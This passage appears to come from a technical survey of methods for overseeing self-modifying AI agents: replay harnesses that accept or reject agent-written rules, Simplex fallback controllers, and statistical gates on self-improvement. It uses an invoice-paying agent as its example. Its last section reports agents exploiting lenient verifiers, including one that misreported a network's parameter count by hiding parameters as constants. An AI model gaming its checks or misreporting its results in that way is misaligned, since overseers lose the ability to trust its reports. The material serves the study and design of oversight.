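McCamant and Ernst tested the method on an upgrade of the Linux C library, which almost every program on the system uses. They recorded 20 minutes of ordinary use of 48 programs. The library had only a limited test suite, so for each program they used the other programs' calls as the tests. Of the 76 procedures that at least four programs used, the tool correctly approved 57, correctly reported changed behaviour in ten, and gave false warnings about nine. All 48 programs worked with both versions of the library, so even the ten real differences were harmless to these programs. A user upgrading one program would have had to investigate an average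 of 2.69 procedures, without finding a problem.

The tool also flagged two changes that did cause trouble. One made `mktime`, which converts a date to a number, reject dates before 1970, so the `date` command refused dates that it used to accept. Red Hat had shipped the changed library under the same version number as the unchanged one, so a check of version numbers would have missed it. Daikon couldn't express the correct behaviour of `mktime`, but it did find that the new version left some fields unset, a symptom of the change. The other change rounded file times to the nearest second instead of cutting off the fraction, which could date a file in the future and make a build fail. In both cases, the tool gave a warning for every program tested. But the researchers chose these changes because they were known to be incompatible, so the results don't show how often the tool would miss a harmful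 change.

To reduce false warnings, McCamant and Ernst also compare the old component with itself. Any warning from that comparison must be false, so a warning that appears only with the new version deserves attention first.

For the invoice agent, the method would be biased towards old behaviour, as backward compatibility is. It would warn about a correctly converted ledger, and a person would have to recognise the change as an improvement.

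The scorer poses the opposite problem, because few properties hold for every score. Both the old and new scorers return numbers between 0 and 1, so the new one passes a check on that range. However, the share of invoices scored above 0.8 fell from 25% with the old scorer to 7.5% with the new one. A harness could record such frequencies too, but someone would have to decide how large a change to allow.

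### Replaying cases that failed and cases that worked

Replay uses particular cases, so it doesn't need a property that always holds. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, an agent writes rules for its own later work, and an external gate accepts or rejects each one. A rule for the invoice agent might be "read the currency on the invoice before recording it".

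An evaluator scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as task completion and correct use of tools. After a failure, the agent studies the record and writes a rule. When replay is possible, the harness reruns up to three sessions with that kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, all with the new rule in force. A protected session is one that scored well on at least one measure. Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the change in measure $j$ on session $i$, and let $t$ be the measure that the rule should improve. The harness keeps the rule if

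$$\Delta_t(i) \geq 0.05 \text{ for some failed session } i, \qquad \Delta_j(i) > -0.05 \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

Suppose the currency rule raises task completion on a failed session from 0.40 to 0.70 but lowers tool use on a protected session from 0.90 to 0.80. The harness rejects the rule because the loss exceeds the margin, and no gain can offset such a loss.

Over 16 runs with four language models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244. Replay settled about 800 of these decisions, accepting 420 rules and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not helped, and the other 211 (55%) had fixed their target but caused measurable damage elsewhere. Those 211 were a third of the 631 rules that improved their target on replay.

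That share may be too high or too low. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and the study didn't repeat replays to check whether the verdicts were stable. With five sessions and four measures, the harness makes 20 comparisons. If each had a 2% chance of dropping by 0.05 by chance alone, a harmless rule would fail a third of the time. But two protected sessions are a very small sample. If a rule harms one session in ten, two randomly chosen sessions will reveal the harm only 19% of the time.

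When replay was impossible, the harness checked whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions. This weaker test has no protected cases, and it rejected no rules on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks the harness could not replay.

Rules that pass one at a time can also do harm together. In one run, the agent's advantage over an unmodified agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A second check in the harness replayed its stored cases under all the active rules, but it was designed to detect a drop of 0.05 on a single case, not a smaller decline spread over many tasks.

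Agents with the harness scored higher than unmodified ones in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. The study didn't include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from rejecting bad rules. The harness also made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

Replay would be useful for the urgency scorer if the harness had a record of the right decision for each old invoice. It has a record of which held-back invoices led to late fees, but not of what would have happened if the invoices paid at once had been held back. A new scorer that holds back more invoices will differ from the old one on invoices that were paid at once. Running both scorers side by side would show where they disagree, but not which one is right.

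### A region from which a trusted controller can recover

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design for replacing software in factories and defence systems while they run. Simplex lets a new controller run without requiring evidence that it is correct, but only while a simpler, trusted controller could still keep the system safe.

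*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast but unproven program may rearrange a list but can't add, remove or alter its items. A checker then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

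A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to. The recovery region $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Take a vehicle driving towards a wall, with a trusted controller that simply brakes. If the brakes slow it by $b$ metres per second every second, then at speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. With $d$ as the distance to the wall,

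$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{ (d, v) : d \geq \frac{v^2}{2b} \right\}.$$

Let $b$ be 5 and the speed 10 metres per second, so the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. At 14 metres from the wall it is inside the region. Suppose Simplex checks the state every half-second, and an unproven controller can accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared between checks. By the next check, the vehicle could be 8.75 metres from the wall at 11 metres per second, when it would need 12.1 metres to stop. Simplex therefore has to switch to the brakes at 14 metres. At 20 metres it could let the new controller continue, because the vehicle would still be at least 14.75 metres from the wall at the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this common practice of shrinking the region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change.

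For more complicated machines, engineers calculate the region from a mathematical model. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) does this for a trained network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The region is an ellipsoid in the space of the cart's and pole's positions and speeds. Every state inside it is safe, and the trusted controller keeps the cart and pole within it. The proof of this doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after retraining.

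Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on a similar pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs in the controller while it ran. They report that these changes could improve the control but never make it worse. An upgrade also goes through a trial stage, in which the new controller receives live inputs and any state it needs, but Simplex does not use its output until it has settled.

Passenger aircraft use the same principle. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has an advanced controller and a simpler one based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. The advanced controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

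The guarantee depends on a trusted controller that the new software cannot corrupt and that always runs in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the part that decides when to switch must work in every control cycle. Sha and colleagues also assume the system can observe and control the machine's state.

For a language agent, the hardest part is finding a trusted fallback. The simplest choice is to stop and ask a person, but an invoice may fall due before the person replies. The agent's previous version could also serve as the fallback, like the 747's control laws, but nobody has proved that version safe, and it may not be able to read the new ledger. A narrow job can have a better fallback, such as a short program that pays each invoice on its due date.

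That program has a recovery region. Suppose the account holds €60,000 and invoices for €45,000 fall due before the next income arrives. The new scorer can select up to €15,000 of other invoices for early payment, and the fallback will still be able to pay everything on time. If it selects €20,000, the harness should block the payments. This check doesn't require anyone to specify what any invoice should score.

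The region covers only the danger of running out of money, so a €10,000 payment to the wrong supplier stays inside it. Simplex has difficulty with such errors because an agent can go from a safe state to an irreversible mistake in one step, whereas a vehicle approaches a wall gradually. Sha and colleagues measure the safety margin of a system with separate states by counting the hazardous states between normal operation and an accident. An email that reveals a supplier's bank details passes through no such state, but an outbox that holds messages for review would add one.

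### How mistakes add up over many changes

An agent that changes itself often can also treat each change as an experiment. A part of the harness called the gate compares the new version's average score with the current one's and keeps the better version. If the gate accepts any higher score, luck will get some bad changes through. A stricter gate might allow a useless change a chance $\alpha$ of passing. But over $k$ independent tests of useless changes, the chance of accepting at least one is

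$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k,$$

which for $\alpha = 5\%$ reaches 40% after ten tests and 92% after fifty.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this total. Their design replaces the Gödel machine's proof that a change is useful with a statistical test, and all the tests share one error budget $\delta$. If test $k$ has level $\alpha_k$, then

$$P(\text{any false acceptance}) \leq \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \cdots \leq \delta.$$

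The first step holds because the chance that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The tests needn't be independent, so the agent can use earlier results to decide what to try next. One suitable schedule is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

When the levels are added, each $1/(k+1)$ cancels the next term's $1/k$, so the total never exceeds $\delta$ however many tests the agent runs.

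A smaller level $\alpha_k$ requires stronger evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, one simple test accepts a change if its average gain over $n$ fresh cases exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)/n}$. The table uses $\delta = 5\%$ and $n = 200$.

| Test | Level $\alpha_k$ | Budget used so far | Gain needed (points) | Risk so far if every test used 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 19 | 5% |
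| 2 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 22 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.5% | 28 | 40% |
| 50 | 0.002% | 4.9% | 33 | 92% |

Few changes improve an agent by 19 points. For a true gain of five points, this test needs about 3,000 cases to have an even chance of accepting the change on the first attempt, and about 6,200 on the tenth. More sensitive tests need fewer cases, but there is a limit to how much they can reduce the number. Wu, Yin and colleagues calculated that by the tenth test, no method limited to 512 comparisons could accept a certain modest improvement more than 15% of the time, and their own test accepted it 5% of the time.

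The test must also use cases that were not used to select the update. In one experiment, the gate tested two successive updates from further training of an image classifier. It accepted the first, which gained 11.9 points on 25,000 newly drawn comparisons. It rejected the second, which had gained 0.4 points on the images used to select it but lost 0.02 points on the new draw.

The number of past tests is part of the agent's state and has to persist through every update and restart, because a harness that started again at test 1 would use the same budget twice.

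In a simulation with known true scores, a gate that checked only eight cases accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget, no run accepted one, but the tests used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test with no shared budget also accepted none, and used fewer comparisons. In other simulations, the budget did reduce false acceptances, from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and the agents ended with lower scores because they also rejected useful changes.

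### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, relax the goal. Their gate, TRUST, doesn't try to avoid every mistake. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{bad changes accepted}}{\max(1,\ \text{changes accepted})}\right] \leq q.$$

One mistake among ten accepted changes matters less to this average than one among two, so each acceptance lets the gate be more lenient. The experiments used $q = 0.30$ and 30 rounds. If the budget is spread evenly, the level starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.01 with each accepted change, reaching 0.04 after three. A language model adjusts the levels to give more of the budget to changes that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if its choices are poor.

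Gao and colleagues compared gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models and 200 validation examples. A greedy gate accepted any change that raised the score, and 45.59% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on separate test questions, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. Two gates based on the Statistical Gödel Machine were too strict for this amount of data. One accepted no changes, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

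Agents using the greedy gate gained almost as much by the end as those using TRUST, an average of 23.6 points against 24.8, because the gate also let through many good changes. But their scores fell by an average of five points at some stage, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. Only the final version may matter if an agent changes itself between runs, but if it does so while paying invoices, the company bears the cost of every bad version in between.

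TRUST's formal guarantee is looser than the measured result. A change counts as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least ten points, so three changes that each lost nine points could take an agent from 90% to 63% without any of them counting as bad. The proof also depends on a correction for reusing validation examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size for it from data.

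Both gates compare averages, so an accepted change can still break many cases that used to work. Their tests also run each version on complete tasks from the start, so they don't cover the state that a live update would carry over, such as a queue of old scores.

### Agents that outgrow their data

Some changes alter what an agent can learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies a "utility–learning tension", in which a change can improve an agent's results on the data it has while making those results a poorer guide to new cases.

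A learner's VC dimension measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of cases that the learner can label in every possible way. A rule that calls an invoice urgent if its amount exceeds some limit has a VC dimension of 1, because it can't call the smaller of two invoices urgent and the larger one not urgent. A rule based on a polynomial of degree 79 can match any labels on 80 invoices with different amounts, so a perfect score on those 80 is no evidence that it will label the next one correctly.

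Suppose an agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit. If the degree has no limit, no fixed amount of data can guarantee that the agent's choice will work on new cases. Wang and colleagues prove that such a guarantee can hold for every possible source of data only if the set of all rules the agent could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

Their remedy has two gates. One requires every new version to stay within a family of rules whose VC dimension is at most $K$. The other requires the error on $n$ validation cases to fall by more than $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having and, apart from a constant,

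$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 cases and $\delta = 5\%$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.11 if $K$ is 10, but about 1 if $K$ is 1,000. Error rates run from 0 to 1, so no improvement could be large enough to pass when $K$ is 1,000. The required margin also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 0.30 and each accepted change removes at least 0.05, the agent can make at most six changes.

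If the harness freezes one candidate and tests it on fresh cases, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does, the result is equally reliable however flexible the candidate is. Flexibility matters when the agent learns from the same limited data, or reuses it to choose among many versions. The theorem's guarantee also covers the worst case, which can make it too strict in practice. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its size, so a cap low enough for the guarantee to hold with a few hundred invoices would exclude any language model, yet language models often do well on new cases.

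*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a later paper by the same researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), extends the argument to correction. A test of an agent's current behaviour doesn't show whether the agent will still learn from feedback after its next few changes. The agent might keep performing well while corrections have less and less effect, or affect only the exact case corrected. The researchers propose testing for this by giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how far its behaviour changes. So far, their evidence is a small synthetic study.

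### When the verifier is wrong

All these tests assume that the scores measure the right thing. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system in which agents search for better solutions to technical problems and a program called a verifier scores those solutions. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times in all, and they exploited two of the verifiers for a full round of work before Ganesan fixed them. In one task, agents had to build the smallest possible network that could add ten-digit numbers. One agent reported a network with a single parameter, but it had moved four others into the program as constants, so the true count was five. Of the 39 runs that appeared to improve on their starting solution, eight owed some or all of the gain to a verifier that Ganesan later corrected.

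The system kept its scoring code out of the agents' reach, but this protects mistakes in the code as well as correct rules. Hidden test cases helped, as did trying the verifier on examples with known answers. Reading the agents' notes also helped, because the agents had described the loophole in two of the four incidents.

In one run, an agent wrote a verifier whose score was reversed, so worse solutions ranked higher. The system had tested the verifier on known cases, asked a second agent to fool it, and had a third agent check the final answer independently. Ganesan explains that these precautions missed the fault because they tested whether the verifier accepted valid solutions, but not whether it ranked them in the right order.

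An error budget does not protect against a verifier that omits a cost. Suppose the invoice agent's verifier counts late fees but not overdraft interest. A scorer that rated all 80 invoices above 0.8 would incur no late fees and get a perfect result, but the company would pay €2,400 in interest, compared with a total cost of €320 under the old scorer. More test cases would only strengthen the apparent evidence for accepting the new scorer. The company could catch the mistake beforehand by running the verifier on this obviously bad scorer and checking whether the scorer ranks below the old one.
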